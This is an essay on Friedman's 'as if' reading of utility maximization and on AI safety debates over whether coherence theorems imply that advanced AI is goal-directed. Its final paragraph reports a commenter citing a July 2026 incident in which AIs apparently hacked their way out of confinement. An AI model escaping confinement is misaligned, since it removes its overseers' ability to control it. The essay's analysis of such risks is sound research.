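# The "as if" reading of utility maximization and what coherence implies about AI goals

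## What Friedman meant by "as if"

Utility maximization is the standard model of rational choice in economics and decision theory. The theorist gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and predicts that the agent (a person, a firm, a machine) will take the option that scores highest. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI use the same mathematics. Some of them argue, mostly on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, that a capable AI will behave like a utility maximizer. This makes it easy to picture a machine with a goal written somewhere inside it, and raises the question of whether an AI contains a utility function if its behavior fits one.

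Economists had a version of this argument about businessmen in the 1940s. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Milton Friedman (1953) gave the answer that most economists still remember, which is that people and firms may behave *as if* they maximized something without doing the calculations. His essay was about how to test economic theories and didn't discuss AI, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

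A preference ranks one thing above another, and a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, uses the example of someone for whom a holiday in Greece has utility 60,000 and losing five euros has utility −7. When the outcome is uncertain, the theory uses expected utility, the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a bet gives this person one chance in 10,000 of the holiday and otherwise costs five euros. Its expected utility is 0.0001 × 60,000 + 0.9999 × (−7), or about −1. If doing nothing has utility 0, the person should decline. At one chance in 5,000, the expected utility rises to about +5, and the person should accept.

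Moscati notes that what the numbers stand for is controversial. The use of the theory is also controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists three uses: as an account of how people should decide, as an account of how they do decide, and as a device that describes their choices correctly but may get their psychology wrong. The "as if" reading belongs with the third use, since it takes a utility function to describe an agent's choices and leaves open how the agent makes them.

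### Leaves, a billiard player and firms

Friedman was answering critics who had looked at how businessmen set prices. In textbook theory, a firm expands output until the cost of one more unit equals the revenue from selling it. The critics pointed out that managers do not consult schedules of these costs and revenues, and often could not draw them up. Friedman thought this was true but irrelevant, because he held that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is whether its predictions agree with experience for the class of phenomena it is meant to explain.

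Friedman made his case with the hypothesis that the leaves on a tree grow as if each one sought as much sunlight as it could get, given where its neighbors are, and as if it knew the laws of optics and could move at once to any free spot. The hypothesis predicts that leaves will be denser on the south side of a tree than on the north, but less so, or not at all, on the northern slope of a hill or where something shades the south side. Observation bears this out. Leaves don't know optics and can't move from place to place, but the hypothesis is only that their density is the same as if they did and could.

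A better hypothesis is that sunlight helps leaves grow, so more leaves survive where there is more sunlight. Friedman also preferred this hypothesis, because it belongs to a more general theory that covers many other phenomena and has passed many more tests that it could have failed. He denied that he preferred it for its greater realism.

Friedman's billiard player, an example he had already used with the statistician Leonard Savage, is closer to human choice. One could predict an expert's shots by assuming that the player knows the formulas for the best directions of travel, judges the angles exactly by eye, calculates very quickly and then sends the balls in the directions the formulas give. The predictions would probably be excellent. Asked how he chooses his shots, the player might say that he "just figures it out".

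Friedman applied the same reasoning to firms. He argued that under a wide range of circumstances they behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and pursued every line of action to the most profitable point. A manager's report of pricing at average cost, in his view, is about as informative as the billiard player's report of rubbing a rabbit's foot. He compared surveys of such managers to asking people in their eighties how they came to live so long.

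### Why the predictions might hold

Friedman gives a rule for judging theories by their predictions, and a separate reason to expect these particular predictions to come true. Readers often confuse the two. A theorist could accept the rule and still not know, before looking, whether billiard players or firms would behave as the formulas require.

Friedman's reason was selection. A player who could not get essentially the same results as the formulas would not be an expert. A firm whose behavior strays far from profit maximization loses resources, and survives only if someone adds resources from outside. He said explicitly that the immediate cause of a firm's behavior could be anything, including habit and chance. Whatever the cause, a firm prospers when its behavior happens to be profitable.

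Paul Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics" ("F53")*, finds the same structure in all three examples. Friedman replaces the real process (growth, practice, business habit) with rational calculation, which has roughly the same effects and is easier to handle mathematically. A sketch of selection theory makes the substitution credible. This differs from ignoring air resistance in a physics problem, where the physicist can add the missing factor back and get gradually closer to the truth. No series of small corrections would turn a leaf's supposed calculations into a description of how it actually grows.

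The selection argument explains why behavior would fit the formula whatever produced it, so the stronger the argument is, the less we can infer from the fit about how an agent works inside. The same reasoning may apply to AI training, which also keeps what scores well and discards what does not. The argument covers only agents that have been through selection, so it gives no reason to expect a beginner at billiards or a firm living on subsidies to fit the formula.

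Friedman put still more weight on the long record of economists applying the profit hypothesis to specific problems without contradiction. This record is scattered through memoranda and monographs, and he conceded that it is extremely hard to document, so a skeptic can check little of it.

### Expected utility as an "as if" hypothesis

Five years before the essay, Friedman and Savage had applied "as if" to expected utility in their 1948 paper, "The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk". As Schilirò (2017) recounts in *Economics versus psychology. Risk, uncertainty and the expected utility theory*, the paper began from the puzzle that the same people pay to get rid of risk when they buy insurance and pay to take it on when they buy lottery tickets.

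Utility maximization easily explains why people buy insurance. Suppose a homeowner's utility is the square root of wealth, so that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The homeowner has $250,000 (utility 500) and faces a 1% chance of a fire that would leave $10,000 (utility 100). Without insurance, expected utility is 0.99 × 500 + 0.01 × 100 = 496, the same as having $246,016 for certain. The homeowner should therefore pay up to $3,984 for full cover, although the average loss is only $2,400. But somebody with this utility function will never buy a lottery ticket, even at fair odds, and earlier economists had concluded that utility maximization could not explain choices under risk. Friedman and Savage instead proposed a utility curve on which each extra dollar adds less utility than the last over some ranges of wealth and more over others. A person whose wealth lies at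 the right point on this curve will both insure and gamble.

Friedman and Savage expected the objection that nobody consults a wiggly utility curve before buying a lottery ticket. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, quotes their reply. They claimed only that people facing certain kinds of risky choices act as if they knew the right odds and had calculated which option had the highest expected utility. They added that they could not see what it would mean to say that people really do calculate expected utilities, or how anyone could test it. They judged the hypothesis by its results.

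By that standard the 1948 paper is a modest success. Friedman and Savage listed five facts about behavior, including that people prefer larger certain incomes to smaller ones and that many people on low incomes buy both insurance and lottery tickets, and then chose a curve to fit them. Friedman's later essay distinguishes the facts used to build a hypothesis from the new facts used to test it, and he and Savage used these five mostly to build theirs.

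Harder tests have gone badly. One comes from the economist Maurice Allais, and Starmer sets it out with these payoffs. First choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Then choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. Write *u* for utility and set the utility of winning nothing at zero. The first choice requires

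*u*($500,000) > 0.89 *u*($500,000) + 0.10 *u*($2.5 million),

which simplifies to 0.11 *u*($500,000) > 0.10 *u*($2.5 million). The second choice requires exactly the reverse. No assignment of utilities to these sums of money fits both. Savage himself made the inconsistent pair of choices when he first met the problem, and changed one of them after thinking it over.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a more serious problem for the theory, which is that people may choose differently when the same outcomes are described differently. They asked subjects to choose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the first program was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% of subjects preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. A second group read that 400 people would die for certain under the first program, which is the same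 outcome, and only 22% chose it.

Markets may discipline people in a way that questionnaires do not, so the selection argument could in principle still support expected utility theory. Starmer reports some evidence of this discipline. People usually demand far more to give up a good than they would pay to acquire it, contrary to standard theory, but the gap shrinks when they take part repeatedly in certain auctions. However, he found little direct evidence that markets push people towards expected utility in particular. Friedman's account of why unprofitable firms disappear does not automatically apply to a person who chooses inconsistently between lotteries.

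### The objection about unfamiliar conditions

These failures suggest a general complaint against "as if" models. A model that leaves out the process may predict well for years without giving its user any warning of where it will fail. If somebody builds a high wall on the south side of Friedman's tree in July, the hypothesis that leaves seek light, taken literally, predicts that they will be on the other side by the afternoon. Anyone who knows that leaves grow and cannot travel would not expect this. The two accounts make the same predictions about trees that have had time to adjust, but different predictions when conditions change quickly.

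Friedman replied that a theory includes a statement of the conditions under which it works, which he called "an essential part of the hypothesis". The formula for a body falling in a vacuum, *s* = ½*gt*², gives the distance fallen *s* after time *t*, with *g* the acceleration due to gravity. It works very well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, despite air pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch. It is wildly wrong for a feather, and noticeably wrong for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, even though the air is thinner there, because the ball reaches a top speed long before it lands. Physicists learned these limits by comparing predictions with results, and could not have worked them out just from the statement that the formula "assumes a vacuum".

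Friedman also thought economists could predict how a permanent rise in the cigarette tax would affect retail prices by treating cigarette makers as if they were perfect competitors selling an identical product. The same assumption would have given the wrong prediction under price controls in the Second World War. Costs rose, so perfect competitors held to the legal price would have cut production, but the firms largely kept to the legal prices and produced substantially more. Friedman's explanation was that each firm wanted to protect its market share and the prestige of its brand. He was confident that economists would have predicted this.

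Perhaps they would, but they would have seen it by knowing something about cigarette firms that the competitive model leaves out. The reply therefore works where experience or a more general theory has already established the limits, as the physics of air resistance does for falling bodies. Friedman admitted that he did not know the limits for the leaves or how to define them, though he guessed that they had to do with the kind of tree and the soil. An AI system in circumstances that nobody has observed seems more like the leaves than the ball, because its past choices may fit a utility function very well without showing how far the fit extends.

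### Tools or descriptions

Scholars still disagree about what position the essay defends. On the standard reading, Friedman is an instrumentalist. Instrumentalists regard theories only as tools for prediction, so the question of their truth does not arise. Realists take a theory's success as a sign that it is at least roughly true and that the things it refers to exist. The philosopher Uskali Mäki has tried to reread the essay as a realist statement. Hoyningen-Huene thinks it is a mistake to ask which label fits, because Friedman was describing how economists work, and physicists routinely use convenient substitutes without giving up realism. For example, they have modeled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid while knowing that it consists of particles.

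This dispute matters less than its length suggests, at least for AI. Mäki's realist reading sets aside substitutions such as the calculating billiard player as too fictional to count. So neither side argues from the player's good shots that the player has formulas in their head.

Friedman discussed a case where an investigator needs to know what happened inside firms. In some industries every seller quotes a delivered price that includes freight from one agreed place, wherever the goods come from. An economist who wants to predict when this practice will appear can assume that firms seek profit by any means, including monopoly, and check the prediction against markets. A prosecutor who wants to prove a conspiracy needs letters and memoranda. Friedman wrote that the economist's success does not guarantee the prosecutor's, though it should raise confidence somewhat, by an amount that is hard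 to state. Someone who asks whether an AI contains a utility function is in the prosecutor's position and would need evidence from inside the system.

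## How a utility function is constructed from choices

Friedman and Savage picked a utility curve to fit what they knew about insurance and lotteries. A few years earlier, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had worked out which patterns of choice can be described by a utility function. They proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms ranks its options exactly as a maximizer of expected utility would. This kind of result is called a representation theorem.

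The axioms concern lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, and a certain outcome is just a lottery with one prize. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses four axioms, which come to this for any lotteries *L*, *M* and *N*:

- Completeness: the agent prefers *L* to *M*, prefers *M* to *L*, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers *L* to *M* and *M* to *N* also prefers *L* to *N*.
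- Continuity: if *M* ranks between *L* and *N*, then some mixture of *L* and *N* is better than *M* and another is worse.
- Independence: mixing *L* and *M* with the same *N* in the same proportion does not change which of them the agent prefers.

If an agent's preferences obey all four, there is a function *u* from outcomes to numbers such that the agent finds *L* at least as good as *M* exactly when

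Σ *L*(*ω*)*u*(*ω*) ≥ Σ *M*(*ω*)*u*(*ω*).

Here *L*(*ω*) is the probability that *L* gives outcome *ω*, and each sum runs over all outcomes, so the two sides are the expected utilities of the lotteries. In the debate about AI, "coherence" means satisfying axioms like these.

People's choices can violate these axioms. The choices Allais described violate independence, because his second pair of gambles differs from the first only in that an 89% chance of $500,000, shared by both gambles, is replaced by an 89% chance of nothing. It is harder to show that someone violates completeness. *Decision Theory*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that completeness holds automatically if a preference is only a record of what an agent chooses, since the agent has to do something. But if a preference is a judgment that one thing is better than another, an agent may not have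 one.

### From one indifference to a prediction

Suppose somebody hopes to go to a concert. Outcome A is a front-row seat, B is a seat in the balcony and C is no seat, and the concertgoer likes A best and C least. The top and bottom of the scale are a matter of convention, so let *u*(A) = 1 and *u*(C) = 0. To find *u*(B), offer the balcony seat for certain against a gamble between A and C, and vary the odds until the concertgoer is indifferent. Say this happens at a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Then

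*u*(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The same method works for outcomes outside the scale's endpoints. If an even chance of meeting the band or getting no seat is exactly as good as the front row, then meeting the band has utility 2.

The concertgoer now faces a new choice between a 50% chance of the front row and a 60% chance of the balcony, with no seat otherwise. The expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the concertgoer should take the chance of the front row. The ranking of A over B and B over C does not determine this choice, because someone with the same ranking but a *u*(B) of 0.9 should take the balcony gamble, whose expected utility would be 0.54.

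The concertgoer need not multiply anything for this to work. The balcony is as good as a 70% chance of the front row, so by independence a 60% chance of the balcony is as good as a 60% chance of a 70% chance of the front row, which is a 42% chance. The choice is really between a 50% and a 42% chance of the same seat. (This step also treats a lottery over lotteries as equal to a single lottery with the same final odds. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists that as a fifth axiom, while Levine's definition of a lottery builds it in.)

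If we replace *u* with 10 + 20*u*, the front row gets 30, the balcony 24 and no seat 10. The two gambles are now worth 20 and 18.4, so the first still ranks higher. This change never alters the ranking of gambles, because the expected value of 10 + 20*u* is 10 plus 20 times the expected value of *u*. The theorem determines *u* only up to changes of the form *au* + *b*, with *a* above zero. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares them to switching between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The balcony has 70% of the front row's utility on the original scale and 80% on the new one, so we can't learn anything about the concertgoer from either percentage.

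The method also assumes that the concertgoer believes the stated odds. If they suspect that the gamble is rigged and that the real chance of the front row is 50%, the same indifference gives the balcony a utility of 0.5. Levine points out that when an observer knows neither an agent's beliefs nor its goals, many combinations of the two fit the same behavior.

### Two machines with one utility function

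Two machines could choose between lotteries on the concertgoer's behalf. If probabilities are limited to whole percentages, there are 5,151 lotteries over the three outcomes and about 13 million pairs of lotteries. One machine looks up the right answer for each pair in a table. The other stores the numbers 1, 0.7 and 0 and calculates expected utilities. Because they make the same choices, the construction gives them the same utility function, although only the second machine has anything like a utility function inside it.

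The theorem applies to an agent's choices, whatever internal process produces them. Encyclopedia.com's article on decision theory explains that the theory offers expected utility as a way to assess the results of decision procedures, and does not propose it as a procedure. Friedman's billiard player could make the same shots with or without calculating them.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reads the theorem as a way to describe a choice procedure compactly. With *N* outcomes, a complete list of pairwise choices has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the *N* outcomes is enough to describe them. Lotteries make the number of options infinite, but *N* numbers are still enough to describe the choices of an agent that obeys the axioms. Those numbers can be anything, so the axioms don't determine which outcomes the agent ranks highly. In Shah's view, most of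 what people fear about AI depends on that ranking.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah argues that everything looks like an expected utility maximizer if the observer may choose the utility function freely. Shah is responding to a short argument for worrying about AI. According to that argument, a superintelligent agent would notice, and could fix, any incoherence that humans could notice, so it will look to us like an expected utility maximizer, and such maximizers are dangerous.

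His proof takes one line. A policy is a complete rule saying what an agent does after every possible history, where a history is the whole sequence of states and actions so far. For any policy, let

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent following the policy collects 1 at every step, and no other behavior can do better. Consider a robot that twitches whatever happens, and give it two steps at which it could twitch or stay still:

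| Behavior | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch, then twitch | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Twitch, then stay still | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay still, then twitch | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay still both times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row earns a point at the second step because the robot's policy is to twitch even after staying still. Twitching twice gets the highest total, so the robot maximizes *U* perfectly. If it had been built to stay still, it would have perfectly maximized a different *U*.

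In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) had used the same trick before Shah, for a more hopeful purpose. They let *H* be the set of all histories in which an AI avoids a list of known kinds of misbehavior, and imagined rewarding the AI every few steps if and only if its history so far belonged to *H*. Unless *H* is empty, an agent that maximizes this reward behaves well in this sense, so a suitable reward function exists. But they warned that a reward model might be unable to represent this function or learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

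One of the paper's authors, commenting on Shah's post, pointed out that the difference between the two versions matters when an episode can end early. Suppose the robot has three steps. Twitching at the first step shakes its battery loose and ends the episode, but a technician secures the battery before the second step. Twitching at once earns 1 point in total, while staying still and then twitching twice earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the twitching policy no longer maximizes *U*. This can be fixed by giving no points at any step after the agent has departed from its policy, which is how a reward for staying within *H* works. Staying still first then earns 0, and the twitching policy is optimal again. Shah agreed, and said he had been assuming that episodes never end.

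With that repair the construction is correct, but it is useless for prediction. In the concert example, one measured indifference was enough to predict millions of other choices. Here, an observer must already know what the agent does after every history to write down *U*, so there is nothing left to predict. A *U* chosen afterwards can fit anything the robot does, whereas Friedman's hypothesis about leaves would have failed if leaves had grown more densely on the shaded side of the tree.

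Shah concluded that we can't infer goals just from the fact that a utility function fits an agent's behavior. His other examples include an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A", which isn't trying to bring anything about in the ordinary sense. One could object that such agents are stupid, and the worry is about intelligent ones. Shah answered that an agent could in principle predict the world very accurately and never use its predictions to choose actions. He agreed that nobody would build such an agent, but that is a fact about the people who build AI, and the original argument was supposed to work without such facts.

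### World states and histories

This construction depends on treating whole histories as outcomes. If nothing in the world is random, most of the axioms don't apply, because they deal with probabilities. Transitivity still applies, but an observer can always satisfy it by ranking the one history the agent lives through above the histories it passed up. If outcomes are instead world states, or snapshots of the world at one moment, an agent can face the same pair of states in several situations and choose differently. Its choices may then fit no useful utility function.

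*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (John Wentworth, 2024) gives the example of a robot in a house with a hall and a kitchen. The robot can move freely between them, and only the room it ends up in matters. Its policy is to stay where it is. When it starts in the hall, it could go to the kitchen but doesn't, so the hall must be at least as good as the kitchen. When it starts in the kitchen, it stays there too, so the kitchen must be at least as good as the hall. The only utility function that fits these choices gives both rooms the same number, and that function would fit every other policy as well.

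Wentworth concludes that coherence depends on what the utility function is defined over, and that it is most informative when an agent acts now to influence something far away or much later. His theorem assumes that nothing along the way carries any reward. Without this assumption, an observer can again assign a reward to each step of whatever the robot does. The theorem also leaves out uncertainty, and Wentworth notes that the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in.

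Whether a capable AI's choices are incoherent can depend on whether it cares about states or histories. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) tries defining coherence over time both ways. It considers a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and another $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states, the traveler has spent $150 to get back to the start and could have stayed put, which is the pattern behind "money pump" arguments. If outcomes are histories, the trip need not be incoherent, because the traveler may just like round trips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose argument for coherence Ngo was examining, uses such a trip as an example of incoherence, so he evidently did not have histories in mind.

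Ngo thought that defining preferences over states of the world ruled out too many reasonable preferences. For example, an author might want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world shows whether the author has succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. This goal is unusual but not irrational, and Ngo thinks that people who care about keeping rules or acting virtuously also care about histories. One objection is that the laws of physics are reversible, so the present state does contain the whole past. Ngo replied that expectations about AI should not depend on such fine detail, and that if they did, preferences over states would have all the same problems as preferences over histories.

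A traveler who comes home after visiting San Jose is slightly older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the trip, so the final state is not quite the one they left. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later has also chosen between slightly different pairs of states, because the second time they remember refusing. People ignore such differences when they call a choice inconsistent, but the axioms allow an agent to care enormously about them. If every detail counts, no series of choices can conflict.

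An observer can meaningfully test coherence by grouping states coarsely, for instance by city, and ignoring details such as sunburn. The observer must then judge which features matter to the agent, because the theorem takes the set of outcomes as given. As Ngo put it, no coherence theorem requires an agent's utility function to cover states instead of histories, and he knew of no compelling argument that sufficiently optimized agents would care about states. He suggested giving up formal coherence as a predictor of behavior and talking instead about "goal-directedness", which is at least openly subjective.

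Ngo later added a note saying he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the post's overall argument. His doubt seems to weaken the point about theorems very little, because that point depends only on the fact that von Neumann and Morgenstern allow outcomes to be anything.

### What the agent would have done

The robot in the hall looked inconsistent only because we also knew what it would have done in the kitchen. Wentworth made a similar point against Shah in a discussion on LessWrong. He argued that the appeal to histories works less well once we specify a system's full counterfactual behavior, meaning what it would do in situations that never arise, and that specifying this is often practical for real systems.

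Shah's construction already assumes a complete policy, including what the agent does after histories that never happen, so the extra information has to come from holding the outcomes fixed and varying something else, such as the odds. Suppose X, Y and Z are complete histories, and an agent would choose X over Y but would choose an even chance of Y or Z over an even chance of X or Z. The first choice requires *u*(X) > *u*(Y) and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function fits, even though the outcomes are histories. An observer can make one fit only by treating the act of choosing as part of the history, which makes every choice a choice between new outcomes.

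Shah accepted that expected utility maximization has content when the counterfactual behavior is known. He didn't think this rescued the argument he had attacked, which assumes only that an AI is intelligent or coherent, and he asked how anyone would infer its counterfactual behavior from that. Researchers studying a particular system could learn a lot about what it would do in other circumstances and then ask how coherent or goal-directed it is, but Shah regarded that as a different project. He offered to weaken his title to "Coherence arguments do not imply AI risk", and maintained that anyone arguing from coherence to danger must add assumptions about the world or about which utility functions an AI is likely to have.

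## Whether pressure against losses gives an AI goals

One assumption that might connect coherence to danger is that incoherent agents lose things. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. It starts with an apple. A trader offers it a cherry for the apple and a penny, then a banana for the cherry and a penny, then an apple for the banana and a penny. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with an apple again and three fewer pennies. The trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of pennies or changes its preferences.

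Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits the agent's preferences, because it would need *u*(apple) > *u*(banana) > *u*(cherry) > *u*(apple). Going around the circle is also a dominated strategy, since an agent that kept its apple would have the same fruit and three more cents.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose argument Shah was answering, holds that any process strong enough to produce a very capable AI will also remove losses like this, at least those that humans could predict. He concludes that such an AI will *appear* coherent. Like Friedman's claim about firms, his conclusion describes how the agent behaves and leaves open how it decides.

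### What the theorems prove

People who make this argument often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent risks pursuing dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), examined the theorems and found that none proves this.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms to a utility function and doesn't involve losses. Neither does Leonard Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. "Dutch book" arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they only constrain beliefs. For example, someone who gives both rain and no rain a 60% chance will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it doesn't. They will lose 20 cents whatever the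 weather. Correcting those beliefs would not help the agent with the fruit.

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid losses. Roughly, it shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that give every possible circumstance a nonzero chance. But the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent needs them.

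Money pump arguments rely on assumptions about how an agent will behave. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book with a money pump for each of the four axioms. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If an agent can safely have incomplete preferences, those pumps don't apply to it.

Some readers thought Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. He replied in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *There are no coherence theorems* that the label doesn't matter, because the premise about dominated strategies is false. He seems right about the theorems, but his reply doesn't rule out a weaker argument that losses tend to push agents towards coherence.

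### An egg and a wedding album

An agent that sometimes takes one of two things and sometimes the other may seem indifferent between them, which completeness allows. Thornley tests for indifference by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer either pot once it has an eleventh bill. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

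Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. It holds A and knows that it can swap A for B and then B for A−. Its preferences allow each swap, but if it makes both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

Its preferences don't require either swap, though, so the agent can protect itself by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up A for B, this rule forbids A−, so it keeps the album. This leaves it no worse off by its own preferences, because it never preferred A− to B.

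The rule would make the agent act against its preferences if the agent turned down X and then had to choose between Y, which it considers worse than X, and Z, which it considers worse than Y. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent would have to take Z. But by transitivity Z is also worse than X, so an agent that knew these choices were coming would have seen that everything ahead was worse than X, and would have taken X. Thornley's proof therefore assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will meet, and that it can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

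No utility function fits this agent, although nobody can exploit the gap in its preferences to money-pump it. It might choose B over A on one occasion and A− over B on another, when A is not on offer. A utility function would need *u*(B) ≥ *u*(A) > *u*(A−) ≥ *u*(B), which is impossible.

### Trades the agent does not expect

One objection is that real agents don't know which trades are coming. Thornley answers that losing out through ignorance doesn't show a fault in an agent's preferences. This is fair, because an agent with complete preferences can also turn down a good offer while waiting for a better one that never comes. And if the agent can always keep what it has, it can follow the rule without foresight by refusing any forbidden trade, because what it holds is never worse than anything it has turned down.

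Chance is a bigger problem. Suppose a coin toss decides which choice the agent faces. After heads, it chooses between the egg with a dollar and the album alone. After tails, it chooses between the egg alone and the album with a dollar. There is a gap between the options in both cases, so it might take the album alone after heads and the egg alone after tails, which the rule allows. But if it had made the opposite choice each time, it would have had the same even chance of the egg or the album, plus a dollar either way.

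The agent can avoid this by planning for both results before the toss, which takes more than remembering what it has turned down. If it plans this way for every situation it might face, it may choose as though it had filled the gaps in its preferences. So uncertainty restores some of the pressure towards completeness, at least for agents that know the odds and can plan that far ahead.

Another reader of *There are no coherence theorems* asked for a concrete example of a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences that "doesn't seem very dumb". Thornley replied that he was working on it. The request was reasonable, because the egg and album examples show only that such an agent is possible. But these money pumps don't rule out that possibility, as they would have to do to show that advanced AI *must* have complete preferences.

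Some weaknesses may also not be worth fixing. The agent with the fruit loses nothing unless somebody offers it the right trades in the right order. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales argues that behaving like an expected utility maximizer has drawbacks and only limited benefits. Checking every choice for consistency with every other would take a lot of memory and computation, for instance. It might take less of both to block one particular pump, say by refusing to buy back any fruit sold that day, and leave the circular preferences alone. Bales suggests that working out what goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop is sometimes more useful than building a formal model of how it decides.

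### Coherence as a force

Katja Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the dispute has paid too much attention to logical implication. She accepts Shah's result that any behavior is consistent with some utility function, but replies that coherence could still make some kinds of behavior more likely than others, which would be enough to matter for AI risk.

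Grace describes three ways that pressure against losses might make an agent more coherent. An agent that notices conflicts among its preferences has a reason to resolve them. The people or selection processes that produce an agent have a reason to make it more coherent if they want it to succeed. And coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. None of these requires anyone to have heard of a coherence argument. Grace works through the first in detail and expects the other two to be similar, though she says she hasn't thought them through.

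In one of her examples, an assistant bot buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at first, but can't attend the morning classes or use the gym at all during the day.

An observer could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal, such as one that rewards agreeing with salespeople. But if the bot really wants its user to have money and a gym membership, preferably a better one, and it weighs these differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money by its own standards. It therefore has a reason to change, even though the same behavior would be coherent for a bot with other goals. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, and the other can't agree whether to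 go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the couple who disagree will probably reach an agreement and drive off.

This depends on something inside the bot counting as a preference. Richard Ngo objected that Grace had not explained what that would be, and she admits that the idea is unclear.

Grace also has to show that reform leads towards goals, because an agent could become perfectly coherent by coming to value its own twitches. She thinks this is unlikely. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on something like twelve. It is much less likely to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. It will then want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them, just as a company makes more progress when it stops rotating between three chief executives with different plans. AI systems that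 have anything like preferences will probably start with ordinary ones about money, points or clicks, so Grace expects reform to make them more effective at pursuing these.

This is plausible, but Grace herself says it is a guess about typical processes of reform, and she doesn't know how strong the force is. Humans still make Allais's inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years, so the force can't have been overwhelming for us. An AI that could inspect and edit itself might change much faster.

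### From weak goals to strong ones

Shah replied in the comments on Grace's LessWrong post that she had misunderstood which claim he was disputing. He thought the argument from coherence works if an agent already cares about fairly simple things. He was disputing the idea that an AI must care about something because it is superintelligent, which he didn't find obvious. He thought it was questionable whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything, and that a superintelligent expert system might not either.

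Grace then distinguished having goals weakly from having them strongly. A creature with flickering, conflicting urges towards different outcomes has goals weakly, and pressure against waste might lead it to pursue some of those outcomes systematically. Shah agreed that this argument makes sense, though neither of them knew how strong the effect would be. They also agreed that the pressure probably disappears for a system with no goals. Shah thought the weak step was the earlier one, from being intelligent to having any goals.

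AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary that followed this exchange, includes the same condition. It predicts some pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent, and arguably more goal-directed, "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness".

### What training might add

The dispute resumed in 2026 in the comments under *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. A commenter whom others in the thread identify as Yudkowsky wrote that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well. If the score depends on later outcomes, circular strategies will do badly. An agent could in theory overwhelmingly prefer histories full of circular trades, but the commenter thought that training would eliminate such preferences,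 as evolution had in animals. The commenter cited as evidence a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AIs hacked their way out of confinement. Doing that requires some consistency from one step to the next, though much less than the axioms demand.

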